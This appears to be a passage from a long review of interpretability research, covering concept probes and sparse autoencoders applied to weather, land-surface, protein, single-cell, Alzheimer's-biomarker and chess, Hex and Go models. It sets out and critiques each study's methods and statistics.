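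The network sorted infrared satellite images into eight classes: tropical depression (the weakest kind of cyclone), tropical storm, five categories of hurricane, and a class for regions away from any cyclone. It learned from about 14,000 images of 71 storms and classified about 90 per cent of test images correctly. The storm data were hourly, so consecutive images of a storm look similar. If images of the same storm were in both the training and the test set, 90 per cent is too high an estimate of the network's accuracy on new storms.

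The researchers used TCAV with "eye" as the concept. A small step toward "eye" raised the Category 4 score for 87 per cent of the Category 4 images. For tropical depressions, the figure was 29 per cent. Strong hurricanes usually have a clear eye and depressions don't, so both results fit what meteorologists know.

A step toward "eye" raised the score for only 29 per cent of depressions, so it lowered the score for most of the others. The network may have treated an eye as evidence against a depression, as a forecaster would. Wendoloski and colleagues instead interpret the 29 per cent as a sign that the eye is not important for recognising a depression.

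The choice of concept examples is a bigger problem. The researchers contrasted the images of eyes with photographs of ordinary objects, so the vector may partly represent "satellite image" or "strong storm". Comparing storms of the same strength with and without a visible eye would have been a better test. Wendoloski and Guch's 2019 poster, *Interpretable AI for Deep-Learning-Based Meteorological Applications*, describes repeating the procedure with different object photographs and gives the same percentages. The result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one set of photographs, but every set still consisted of objects.

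The network also responded to much more than the eye. The researchers took 123 images of Hurricane Michael that the network had classified correctly and added noise designed to mislead it, of a kind often too faint for people to notice. The network then got only one image right with one method of generating the noise, and none with another. Much of the noise seemed to fall on cloud-free areas. Forecasters told that the network uses the eye therefore can't assume that empty sky has no effect on its answer.

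Wendoloski and colleagues present the network as a demonstration and call the result for the eye obvious. Later weather studies have tried harder problems. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework* (2025) extends TCAV to a model of rainfall, where the concepts are patterns that develop over both space and time. *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (2026) starts from features that a sparse autoencoder has learned and looks for the ones that respond to typhoons. It ranks every feature by

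Δ = average activation in typhoon patches − average activation in other patches

where a patch is a small part of the weather map. This ranking is quick to compute, but it favours features with large values. Suppose feature A averages 0.9 in typhoon patches and 0.1 elsewhere, and feature B averages 5.0 and 4.0. Feature B ranks higher, with a Δ of 1.0 against 0.8, although A may distinguish typhoons much better. A feature for warm seas could also rank high, because typhoons form over warm water.

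### Features of the land surface

AlphaEarth, a Google model, summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers. Researchers use these numbers to map crops or forests from a few labelled examples. But most of the numbers are hard to interpret because they mix several properties, so the same value could occur in deciduous forest in one region and irrigated cropland in another.

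Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these properties. Their main autoencoders rewrote the 64 numbers as a combination of 1,024 features, about 16 of which were active for any one square. They then compared the features with published maps of land cover, soil and climate, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. They counted a feature as matching a class if its strength separated squares of that class from other squares with an AUC of at least 0.65, or if it was reliably inactive on that class.

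A typical one of the original 64 numbers matched 12 of the 20 groups, whereas 88 per cent of the features matched at most one. However, 80 per cent of the features matched no group at all, and only 8 per cent matched exactly one. An autoencoder with random feature directions scored 89 per cent on the same measure, so we can't infer much from the 88 per cent figure about what the features represent.

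The main reason is that each feature is active on so few squares. For a feature that is simply on or off,

AUC = 0.5 + (t − f) / 2

where t is the share of the class's squares on which the feature is on, and f is the share of other squares on which it is on. Suppose a feature switches on for 10 per cent of forest squares and nowhere else. It could be a perfect sign of one kind of forest, but its AUC for "forest" would be only 0.55, so it would count as matching nothing.

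Benson and colleagues also picked the most specific match for each group. These features were more specific than the best of the original numbers but worse at detecting their own group, with an average AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.84. Some agreement with land-cover maps is unsurprising, because AlphaEarth's training included reconstructing such maps.

Features that match only part of a class could lead to discoveries, since they might mark a type of forest that the maps don't distinguish. Benson and colleagues picked out three features that were active mainly on trees and shrubs, and looked at the 2,000 places where each was strongest. For one feature, 80 per cent of these places had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91 per cent had a subarctic or continental climate, and for the third, 39 per cent had a hot semi-arid climate.

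These might be three types of vegetation or just three parts of the world. Climate changes gradually across a continent, so nearly any compact region will have a fairly uniform climate. When the researchers divided forests into compact groups at random, the groups matched the climate maps about as well as the features did. The researchers conclude that only data collected on the ground could show whether the features separate kinds of vegetation.

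Benson and colleagues also tested whether the features could help warn users when a model trained to estimate tree height in one region may go wrong in another. A common approach is to measure how far a new square lies from the training squares, assuming that unfamiliar squares produce larger errors. The researchers simulated 88 moves to new places or climates. Measuring distance with the features predicted the errors better than measuring it with the original numbers in 77 of the 88 cases for tree height, but in only 41 for elevation. They describe the method as a research idea that is not yet ready to use.

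Benson and colleagues cite several related studies of physical models. King, Pettersen and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to geophysical models, and MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied them to a weather model. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) used the learned features to steer a network that stands in for a fluid simulation. Steering is a more informative test than matching features to names, because it can show whether the model uses those features. According to Benson and colleagues, sparse autoencoders have consistently found interpretable structure in scientific models, but their own results with random directions give reason to question how much of that structure the models had learned.

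### Matching features to a protein database

Protein researchers can check features against a more detailed reference, the SwissProt database. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. SwissProt records what many residues do, such as holding a zinc atom in place. A researcher can run known proteins through a model and check whether a feature is active on the residues with a particular annotation. In a 2025 paper cited by Benson and colleagues, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues looked for biologically interpretable features in protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text.

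The F1 score, which Ji and colleagues used for polyp diagnoses, can also measure how well a feature matches an annotation:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the feature's active residues that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated residues on which the feature is active. Suppose a set of proteins contains 100 zinc-binding residues, and a feature is active on 40 residues, 30 of which bind zinc. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.43.

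Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated F1 scores for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. They took 35 concepts and found the feature that matched each one best in each of 21 layers. The average F1 depended heavily on the kind of concept:

| Kind of concept | Average F1 of the best feature |
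|---|---|
| Which amino acid the residue is | 0.84 |
| Local shape of the chain, such as a helix | 0.67 |
| Function recorded in SwissProt | 0.21 |

The highest score, for amino acids, is the least informative because the model receives the amino acids as its input. Biologists would most like to find functions, but even the best features matched them poorly. The scores are also on the high side, because the researchers chose the best of several hundred active features for each concept.

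A feature with a low F1 can still be meaningful. Many kinases, a family of enzymes, contain the amino acids histidine, arginine and aspartate in a row, which biologists call the HRD motif. One feature in Boltz-1 was active on the histidine in only 9 of the 23 such sequences in the data, so its recall was low. But in proteins that contained the motif, it was active on nothing else.

### Turning descriptions into predictions

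Jedryszek and Crook wanted a stricter way to check the descriptions that language models write for features. They asked separately whether the examples that activate a feature have anything in common and whether a description of the feature makes correct predictions.

For the first question, they used an odd-one-out test. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five short stretches of protein and had it identify the only one in which a feature was not active. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The results depended on a seemingly minor setting, the maximum length of the language model's replies. On features that clearly tracked one amino acid, it succeeded only 17 per cent of the time when replies were limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), but 97 per cent of the time when the limit was 512.

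The researchers tested 141 features from one layer of Boltz-1. A feature passed if the language model found the odd one out at least half the time, and 17 did. Most of these passes don't require knowledge of biology, because 16 of the 17 features also passed with a simple rule that compared only the amino acids at the active positions. Across all trials, the rule was right 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for the language model.

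For the second question, the language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature without seeing the results of the first test. The researchers then worked out by hand what the description predicted. For example, if a feature "fires on zinc-coordination residues", it should be active at zinc-binding sites more often than chance would explain. Zinc usually binds to the amino acids histidine and cysteine, so a feature that was active on every histidine would also hit many zinc sites. To prevent this from counting as a success, the researchers compared each residue only with others of the same kind:

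enrichment = share of annotated residues where the feature is active / share of annotated residues overall

If 2 per cent of all histidines and cysteines bound zinc, but 20 per cent of those that activate the feature did, the enrichment would be 10. In the study, four features for zinc had enrichments between 6 and 13, and the feature for the HRD motif had an enrichment of 114.

The parts of the descriptions that named an amino acid were all correct, as expected, because the language model's input included the active residues. Sixteen descriptions also included a testable claim about the surroundings, such as a binding site, and 11 of these claims passed the test. Some of the other five may have failed because the data were too sparse to confirm them.

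The test was also not completely independent, because the language model had been given SwissProt annotations near the active residues when it wrote the descriptions, and the test then used SwissProt annotations as the correct answers. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the analysis without the proteins the language model was shown, and every verdict stayed the same. When they also excluded a broader set of proteins, two features became untestable and a third feature no longer passed.

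The study also shows how hard it could be to find new concepts this way. Laboratories can't investigate thousands of features, so they need a way to choose. A reasonable way is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points and keep the features that appear every time. This partly worked, since 9 of the 17 features that passed the odd-one-out test were among the 17 most reproducible. But most of the reproducible features only tracked an amino acid, and the filter would have removed the zinc features and the feature for the HRD motif.

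If the same holds for concepts that biologists don't yet know, a filter strict enough to remove features that exist only because of one training run would also remove many of the most interesting concepts. In this study, measuring how consistently a feature picked one amino acid worked better than reproducibility and kept four of the five features for functional sites. But the researchers thought of this measure after seeing the results on the same features, so it needs testing on others.

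All the motifs the researchers found were already well known to biologists. The researchers also did not change the features to see whether Boltz-1's predictions changed, so the results show that the model encodes zinc sites, but not that it uses them to predict a protein's shape.

### Genes that work together and genes in control

Geneformer and scGPT are models of single cells, trained on measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes but use them to different degrees. Biologists would especially like to know whether such models learn which genes control which others. Two genes may be active at the same time because one switches on the other, because a third gene controls both, or because a dividing cell needs both.

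In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for this difference by training an autoencoder on each layer of both models. Kendiukhov describes the work as the first systematic study of this kind, but Claye, Marschall and colleagues had already looked for biological concepts in single-cell models in a 2025 paper, which Benson and colleagues cite as an application of sparse autoencoders.

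To see what a feature might represent, Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes on which it was strongest with sets of related genes in five databases. For example, if a cell has 2,000 measured genes and a database lists 100 of them as involved in cell division, 20 genes picked at random would include one of those 100 on average. A feature with eight of them among its top 20 is therefore probably related to cell division. The features Kendiukhov found included one for cell division and another for copying and repairing DNA.

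| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the model's training data | About 30 million | About 33 million |
| Features that were ever active | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features that matched known biology | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |
| Features, of 50 tested, that affected matching genes more than twice as much as others | 30 | 0 |
| Transcription factors that passed the gene-silencing test | 3 of 48 | Not tested |

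The first count of features, 82,525, largely follows from the settings of the autoencoders, though Kendiukhov takes it to mean that Geneformer represents at least that many biological concepts. Geneformer has 18 layers, and each layer's autoencoder had room for 4,608 features, which makes 82,944 in total. Only 419 of them were never active. Larger autoencoders would probably have produced a higher count.

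The match rates are also hard to compare between the models. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's rate may be lower because of how it represents gene activity, but part of the difference could come from the cells used. The Geneformer features came from a single line of leukaemia cells, whereas the scGPT features came from immune, kidney and lung cells.

To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov set 50 of them to zero, one at a time, and measured how the model's output changed. The output typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the feature's description as for other genes, and for one feature it changed 114.5 times as much. These 50 features had especially rich matches in the databases, so the typical feature may have a less specific effect.

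The same experiment on scGPT found no such effect, with a typical ratio of 0.98. But Kendiukhov had not kept the original measurements of gene activity and entered a value of 1 for every gene instead. That could easily have hidden an effect, so the result is not good evidence that scGPT does not use its features.

The gene-silencing test concerns transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A technique called CRISPRi reduces the activity of a chosen gene in living cells, and a public dataset records how the activity of other genes changed. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which experimenters had silenced one of 48 transcription factors or one of 52 other genes. If the model had learned what a transcription factor controls, silencing that factor should change the features connected with the factor's known targets.

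At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, so the model's activations reflected the silencing. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2 per cent. Kendiukhov had set 30 per cent as the standard for success. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would pass two or three of 48 factors by chance.

One possible explanation was that the autoencoder had been trained only on leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best result, 5 of the 48 factors passed, but the three that had passed before all failed. This makes luck an even more likely explanation for the passes.

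Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes work together but very little about which genes control which, and that this is a limitation of the model rather than the autoencoder. The first claim is better supported than the second. The new autoencoders had different training data but the same basic design, so a different method might still find information about control. However, a separate study of the model's attention weights, which determine how much each gene's representation draws on the others, had also found little sign of such information, which makes a limitation of the model more plausible.

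The test may also have been too hard. The list of known targets covers only a fraction of the real ones. Kendiukhov used 20 silenced cells per gene, and on average only two or three features changed each time. Some factors may have little effect on their listed targets in leukaemia cells, so even a model with perfect knowledge of gene control would fail the test for those factors. Running the same test on the measured gene activity would show for how many factors a model could pass.

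About half of Geneformer's features matched nothing in the databases, and these could represent unknown biology. Between 95 and 98.5 per cent of them tended to be active together with features that did have a match, so they are probably not pure noise. But Kendiukhov warns against reading much into this, because the analysis divided nearly all the features in a layer into only 6 to 12 groups, so an unmatched feature was almost certain to share a group with a matched one.

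### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's 2026 report, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, makes a stronger claim of discovery. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model built by the neuroscience company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and from methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. The preprint that introduced the model, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, reports high accuracy in detecting both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

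Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades to process such fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and trained a classifier on the results. The patients and the healthy people were similar in age and sex. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

Linear probes showed that Pleiades encoded both a fragment's methylation and its length. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, so the model seemed to use length much more than methylation.

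Fragment length depends partly on how the DNA was packaged in the cell. DNA winds around spools of protein. When the cell dies, enzymes cut the DNA into pieces, but the spools protect the stretches wound around them. Many fragments are therefore about 167 base pairs (DNA letters) long, the length wound around one spool plus a short connecting piece. Shorter fragments may come from cells in which this packaging has changed.

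Goodfire tested the idea without Pleiades by building a simple classifier from measurements of fragment length. The researchers calculated 7 measures, such as the average length and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. This gave 2,478 candidate measures for only 81 people. About 124 of these would differ between patients and healthy people at the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. They therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the 11 measures that were selected at least 90 times.

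They then tested the classifier on 25 people from another study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They built classifiers from the more established kinds of evidence in the same way.

| Evidence used by the classifier | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
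| Types of cell that the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing on people whose data the researchers had not used to build the classifier. Most claims about learned features have less support than this. Goodfire also says that fragment length generalised better than methylation, but with 25 people the two confidence intervals overlap widely. The difference could be real, or it could disappear in a larger group. The same is true of the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 when the classifier used all three kinds of evidence.

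Goodfire also applied the final classifier to a dataset on Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. The company thinks this may mean the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can also fail on a new dataset for technical reasons, such as different sample preparation. A stronger test would compare people with Alzheimer's, people with Parkinson's and healthy people in one study that processed every blood sample the same way.

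Nobody has yet shown why the fragments differ. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect the disease itself or something else that differed between patients and healthy people. The test on 25 new people makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the first dataset, but it can't rule out another difference between the two groups that was present in both studies. Only laboratory experiments could connect the short fragments to changes in particular cells.

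The discovery also relies on a known concept. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours from blood, and Goodfire relied partly on their work when choosing what to measure. The connection with Alzheimer's may be new, as Goodfire says nobody had studied it systematically. A researcher could have tested the idea without looking inside a model, but might not have thought it worth the effort. Goodfire says looking inside the model helps researchers decide which hypotheses to test first.

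Goodfire says in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a page for customers, that experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time. If those studies include people who later develop Alzheimer's, they could show whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear.

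## Which human concepts do game-playing networks learn?

In a board game, a program can check whether any position contains a given concept, such as a pair of bishops, so researchers can label 100,000 positions with almost no effort. Biologists who test a network for a concept depend on databases that are never complete. Game researchers can also measure how well a network plays by having it play thousands of games.

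Games also let researchers look for human concepts in networks that were not trained on human examples. An image classifier learns from categories that people chose, so finding human concepts in it is not very surprising. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so if its network encodes king safety, that concept did not come from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose AlphaZero for this reason and because it plays better than any human.

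### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network receives the current position and the seven before it, and computes two outputs:

(p, v) = f(position)

Here p gives a probability for every possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The search uses both outputs to look ahead. It follows promising moves from the current position, has the network evaluate the position it reaches, and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. During training it does this 800 times before each move. The network then learns to make p match the search's choices and v match the game results. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games for the network to learn from.

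McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, which they compare to a player's intuition as opposed to calculation.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Stockfish 8 is a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. It calculates separate scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space and so on, and combines them into a total. McGrath and colleagues used these scores as concepts and added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

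They then trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For a concept with value c and a layer with activations z, the probe looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights + |b|)

The second part pushes most of the weights to zero, because a probe that could use all 16,384 activations in a layer might fit the training positions by chance. But if the network represents a threatened queen in the activations for the queen's square, the restricted probe may use only the squares where queens are most often threatened and miss threats on the others.

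McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, they used r², the share of the variation that the probe captures. For yes-or-no concepts, they used 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8. They did this for each concept at all 20 layers and at many points in training. Their "what-when-where plots" show which concept becomes readable, after how much training and in which layer.

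Two controls help to interpret the scores. A probe for random numbers checks that a probe can't fit arbitrary values. A probe on the raw board shows how readable a concept is before the network processes the position, since a network can't add information to a position but can make it easier to read. A simple count of one side's pieces was as readable from the raw board as from any layer, so its score isn't evidence of what AlphaZero learned.

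Many other concepts did become easier to predict from the network's activations. By 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe at the tenth layer captured more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. The probe for whether the opponent threatened checkmate became more accurate through the layers of the network. A second training run gave very similar plots.

In the trained network, threats and differences in material were most readable in early layers and much less readable in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in a calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts never became readable, including several about pawns, possibly because there are many pawns and the probes had to ignore most activations.

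McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's chances too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture, because the engine searches through exchanges before relying on the score, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes some account of it. A probe can therefore score poorly because the network evaluates positions differently from the engine, rather than because it lacks the concept.

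### The order in which concepts appeared

To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its expected result:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. Material began to get a substantial weight at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight.

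Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, reached similar conclusions before he saw these results, by looking at 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next version's main advantage was king safety. This is one expert's opinion, but it reduces the chance that the order came from the choice of formula.

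The order differed from human history in some respects. In the surviving games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players gradually tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs could also settle on different moves. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs strongly favoured the Berlin defence and two favoured an older reply.

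McGrath and colleagues also grouped the activations into patterns without using a list of concepts. They found one pattern in the third layer that seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but they could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. Some of these may correspond to ideas that human players lack. Other researchers have since tried to teach such ideas to grandmasters.

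### Templates in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Beginners learn patterns such as the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style agent for nine such concepts. A program generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing a pattern on the board, or scattering its pieces for the examples without it. To account for probes that succeed too easily, the researchers also moved every cell to a fixed random place and trained the probe again:

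selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

A scrambled board contains the same information but no longer makes sense as a Hex position. Patterns along the edge had low selectivity, perhaps because they can occur in so few places that a probe hardly needs the network's representations to detect them.

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could play the patterns. For each concept, they built 100 boards on which the right reply wins and any other loses. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces. However, the opponent is about to win on all of these boards, so an agent that had learned only to block a nearly finished chain might pass many of the tests without recognising a bridge.

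The agent did worse with "dead cells", which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agent isn't penalized for a wasted move that doesn't change who wins. The agent may therefore have little reason to learn some concepts that are correct and useful to people.

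Play generally improved before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern first and the network later learns it by imitating the search. This fits how AlphaZero trains, although they did not test the causal link. They also found that the same pattern was easiest to detect in the last layers when it could win immediately, and in the middle layers when it mattered only later in the game.

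### Players' comments on Go

A program can't easily label vaguer ideas, such as *sente*, a Go term for having the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore took concepts from 458,182 comments that reviewers had written on 9,524 games. If a comment on a position contained one of 30 Go terms, they counted the position as an example of that term. For comparison, they wrote rules for four visible patterns, such as a wall of four stones in a row.

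Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks, one that had learned to imitate moves from existing games and one that had learned by self-play. The probes had average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98 for the visible patterns, and 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms from the comments. The patterns were easiest to detect in early layers and the terms in later ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the comments describe more abstract ideas.

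The lower scores partly reflect the labels. Reviewers often discuss moves that nobody played, and they don't mention a threat that both players can see, so the probe has to predict what a reviewer would write as well as what is on the board. The labels can also make a term look better understood than it is. *Fuseki*, the opening, scored about 0.85, but a probe could do well on it by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The ordinary word "opponents" scored as high, although it isn't a Go concept.

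The scores for the two networks were also highly correlated (0.97), which suggests that a probe's score depended much more on the word than on how the network had learned to play.

### Stockfish's network and its own formulas

Stockfish later adopted a small neural network but kept its hand-written evaluation for a time. Version 14.1 had both, so Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) could compare them on 100,000 positions in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*.

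The old terms explained only part of the variation in the network's evaluation. The paper reports less than half, but the contributions it lists for the separate terms add up to about 75 per cent.

The measured contribution of king safety depends heavily on the formula used to define it. King safety contributed 0.086 to the hand-written evaluation but only 0.019 to the network's, even though the network does account for danger to the king. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed and found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from a nearby rook or queen, while the network evaluated the attack more realistically. The network also detected forks and other threats that the older evaluation needed a search to find.

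McGrath and colleagues took their king safety concept from the same family of formulas. Their probe therefore measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's king safety score, which may differ from Kramnik's judgment of king safety.

### A vocabulary for all board games

Ludii, a system that can play many different board games, has a much broader list. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes 428 concepts named after terms that players and designers use. Software reads some of them from a game's rules, such as whether it involves chance, and calculates others by playing the game many times. For example, in Havannah, which players can win by forming a loop or by connecting parts of the board's edge, 73 per cent of 10,000 random games ended with a loop, though skilled players might produce a very different figure.

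Piette and colleagues propose using the vocabulary to explain how game-playing programs work, but they did not probe a network with it. Its terms apply to many games, so they could help test whether a network trained on several games encodes "capture" in the same way for each. The vocabulary mostly describes rules, equipment and the course of play, so it would be less useful for strategic judgements.

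| Source of the concepts | What a label records | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in a chess engine | The engine's score for the position | The network may have a better version of the concept |
| Patterns placed by a program | An exact arrangement of pieces | The boards may look unlike real games |
| Players' comments | Whether a reviewer used the word | Reviewers leave out the obvious and discuss moves nobody played |
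| Ludii | A property of the rules or of simulated games | The values depend on who plays the simulated games |

### Chess with a shuffled back row

A network could also learn what positions look like when a concept usually appears in them, without learning the concept itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (October 2025). They used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 270 million parameters. It takes each position as a string of characters and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but is much worse at Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order and memorised openings don't help.

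The researchers used six concepts from a collection of 1,500 standard positions that experts had sorted by theme. They then had strong players label 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. These are the results for the most accurate of their three kinds of probe, trained only on standard chess:

| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
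| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, though Lomasov and colleagues describe it as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. Accuracy in the table stays well above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so much of what the probes learned carries over to unfamiliar positions.

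The drop may not come from the model. The probe was also trained only on standard chess, so it may rely on features that accompany a knight outpost there but not in Chess960. Different experts chose the new positions, which may have been harder to classify. Training probes on Chess960 positions should help to settle this, but those probes did about as badly or worse, perhaps because they had so few training examples. The small sample also limits precision. Even if all 240 positions counted for every concept, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

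The model's weaker play in Chess960 is better evidence than the probe results that it depends on familiar positions. The probe results are consistent with this dependence, but they fit a mixture of general concepts and memorised patterns better than pure memorisation.

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer model. Accuracy was typically 70 to 85 per cent in the early layers and 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15, which they describe as a drift toward "alien" representations. The earlier studies suggest a less dramatic explanation: the last layers have to produce a move, which may no longer require keeping the reasons for it in a readable form. AlphaZero's later layers also lost readable information about material and threats. In Hex, concepts that mattered only in the long term were easiest to read in the middle layers, and knight outposts and control of the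 centre are long-term advantages too.

A probe's score can fall even when the network still has the information. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. Yet the reconstructed positions showed the queen correctly, so the numbers must still have contained that information. Lomasov and colleagues used a small neural network as one of their three probes. It could in principle read more complicated encodings than a linear probe can, but it was the least accurate of the three on standard chess.

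### Readable but perhaps unimportant

In the same 2024 paper, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the concepts that probes read most accurately also matter for playing well. They trained versions of Stockfish's network on data with every position containing a particular concept removed. Each version then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they measured the loss of strength in Elo points. A player rated 32 Elo points below an opponent scores about 45.5 per cent.

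| Concept missing from the training data | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Probes on the regular network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69. This is not statistically significant, because with so few concepts a correlation must exceed about 0.81.

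A better guide was how much the probe's accuracy fell when the concept was absent from the network's training. The correlation with playing strength rose to 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural-network probes. For the less important concepts, the probes did about as well on networks trained without them. Being able to read such a concept from a network is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the concept because it helps to win.

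Retraining shows how much a concept helps a network that can learn from it, but not whether the finished network uses the concept for a particular move. Testing that requires an intervention, which McGrath and colleagues explain is difficult in chess. Suppose Black's queen is under attack but can't move without exposing the king to check. Moving the queen to safety would change both "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check". Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may create a combination that no real position produces, and the network's response may not reflect how it normally plays.

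## Can experts learn new concepts from a machine?

McGrath and colleagues mostly searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players already had. People can also pick up unfamiliar ideas from a program by studying its moves. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that surprised Lee and the commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies.

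Those players could see the programs' moves but not the ideas behind them. Schut and colleagues tried to find such ideas inside AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters. They published a preprint in 2023 and reported the results in more detail in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

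### Chosen and rejected lines

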